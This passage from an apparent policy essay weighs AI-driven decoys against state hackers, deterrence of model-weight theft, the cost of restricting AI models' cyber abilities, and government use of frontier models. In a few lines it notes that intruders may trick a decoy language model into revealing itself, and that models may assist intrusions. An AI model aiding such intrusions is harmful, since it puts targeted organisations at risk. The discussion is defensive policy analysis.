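V is the value of the target to the attacker, p is the chance of reaching it, and C is the cost of the operation. The new term, q, measures from 0 to 1 how much the attacker trusts that the stolen material is real and useful. (It is unrelated to the q in the monitoring formula.) The operation is attractive when U is above zero.

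Suppose an agency wants a design worth $10 million to it, has a 20% chance of getting it and spends $500,000 on the attempt. If it trusts what it finds, U is $1.5 million. A defence that only adds $100,000 to the cost leaves U at $1.4 million, and the agency goes ahead. Suppose instead that decoys add the same $100,000, halve the chance of reaching the real design and leave the agency only 60% confident in whatever it takes. Then p q V and the cost are both $600,000, so U is zero. Only $100,000 of the $1.5 million fall in U comes from the added cost. The rest comes from the lower chance of reaching the real design and the agency's doubt about what it has taken. A government that acted on false plans for an aircraft might also be worse off than if it had stolen nothing.

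But if the design is worth $100 million, U is still $5.4 million and the agency continues. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and say that deception is useful against a mission-driven attacker for delaying it and learning its methods. Delay gives monitoring more time to work, as in Lohn's model of layered defences.

The tests so far have measured only the defender's costs. With five open-weight models, the design cut the cost of each session by about 63% compared with a decoy in which the language model does everything. The tests have not yet examined whether attackers believe the decoys or how long they stay. An intruder can compare answers across visits or try to trick the language model into revealing itself. Some of the models revealed themselves unprompted by printing their private reasoning in the middle of what should have looked like ordinary computer output.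 If the attacker is itself an AI agent, wasting its time costs its operators little, though the false information it brings back may still do them some harm.

### Threatening consequences for theft

Gekker and colleagues' top priority is a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems. It would add punishment to the defences that companies build. They propose a detailed and mostly secret policy to guide American officials on how to respond to different acts, such as stealing weights, sabotaging a data centre or coercing a company's staff. They also propose a short public statement, deliberately less specific, to warn other governments that such acts have consequences, for example sanctions.

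They argue that a rival may currently expect no serious consequences for attacking a frontier model, because these models belong to private companies and Washington has never said how it would react to such an attack. No government office is in charge of changing that. They suggest that researchers outside government begin by working out proportionate responses, listing existing legal powers and studying how rivals would read different threats. They aim to reduce the number and severity of attacks, and don't expect to prevent them all.

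Deterring an attacker with threats requires knowing who the attacker is. Gekker and colleagues think the US government can usually identify who is behind a major intrusion, but that proving it in public without revealing secret sources is much harder. The strategy would have to specify in advance whether to act when the accused government denies everything. The Chinese models Lee discusses add to the difficulty. If Claude helps with an attack, Anthropic may have records of what the operators asked for, but no American company would have records from a model run privately. Investigators still have other traces. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the internet domains behind a scanning platform and a relay network that a Chinese contractor group had built, though the group had been at work since 2018.

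The other main objection is the risk of escalation. If the United States promises a specific response, it may have to carry it out in a crisis when it would rather not, and if it stays vague, rivals may not believe it. Naming AI models as strategic assets could also draw attention to how valuable and poorly protected they are. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend that the government be careful about what it says in public.

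Their proposal would also have to separate acts that rivals see as normal from acts they might agree to avoid. The United States steals other governments' secrets too, so it can hardly claim that all theft of information by a spy agency is unacceptable. Its 2015 agreement with China covered only theft for commercial advantage. China would break that agreement by stealing weights to help a Chinese company compete, but arguably not by stealing them for an intelligence agency's own use. Distillation through false accounts is a third kind of act. Reuters reported that in talks in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. A threat that lumped these acts together would be less believable than one limited to sabotage and the theft of weights.

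### What restriction costs everybody else

Most people who ask a model about a software flaw want to fix it. Suppose one user in 10,000 works for a hostile state, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of honest users. For every hostile user it could stop, it blocks about 100 honest ones. If the hostile user then switches to an equally good open model, the filter has harmed only honest users.

Z.ai made a version of this argument in a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, saying that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams rather than controlled by a few companies. Its critics reply that safeguards are hard to enforce after release. Z.ai also profits if people use its model, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may get no access to a restricted model, while an attacker with GLM-5.3 can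 search that program for flaws.

Restrictions and high prices also push honest customers towards other models. AISI found that one long run on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though some models got further than others. The House committees found that American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good. When customers switch, American developers earn less and can observe less.

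Restricting a model may do little from the start against states that have strong models of their own. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that defenders should worry more about open models that attackers can run in private than about the strongest closed model. GLM-5.3 has since made his case stronger. His argument is most convincing for routine work such as scouting networks and managing stolen access, which doesn't require the best model, and less so for building exploits, because in July the newest closed models were well ahead of any that could be downloaded.

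A restriction is easiest to justify when it covers a narrow ability, such as building complete exploits, and ends once open models have the same ability. OpenAI moved in this direction in June 2026, when it made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its specialised hacking model, more permissive, according to Axios. Monitoring can continue after a restriction ends, because it burdens honest users much less than refusals do.

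### When the state is a customer

A developer's own government may also run intrusions, and most of these safeguards are not designed to stop it. An American agency can pass an identity check under its real name. Export controls, distillation rules and the threat of American sanctions don't apply to it. If such an agency targets a foreign ministry, Anthropic's or OpenAI's lead helps the attacker.

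The limits on this kind of use are mainly in the companies' terms. In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies. The exceptions allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as early warning of military activity, but kept the bans on malicious cyber operations, disinformation, censorship and the design of weapons. OpenAI had removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy that January, but still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. It is unclear from the word "malicious" alone whether Anthropic's ban covers lawful intrusions by American agencies.

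A developer can rewrite such terms, and it negotiates them with a government that is both its customer and its regulator, and whose help it needs against foreign spies. Monitoring is also a weaker check here. If an agency runs the model on a classified network, the developer may not be able to see the requests. It would then know as little about its own government's use as about a foreign agency's use of an open-weight model.
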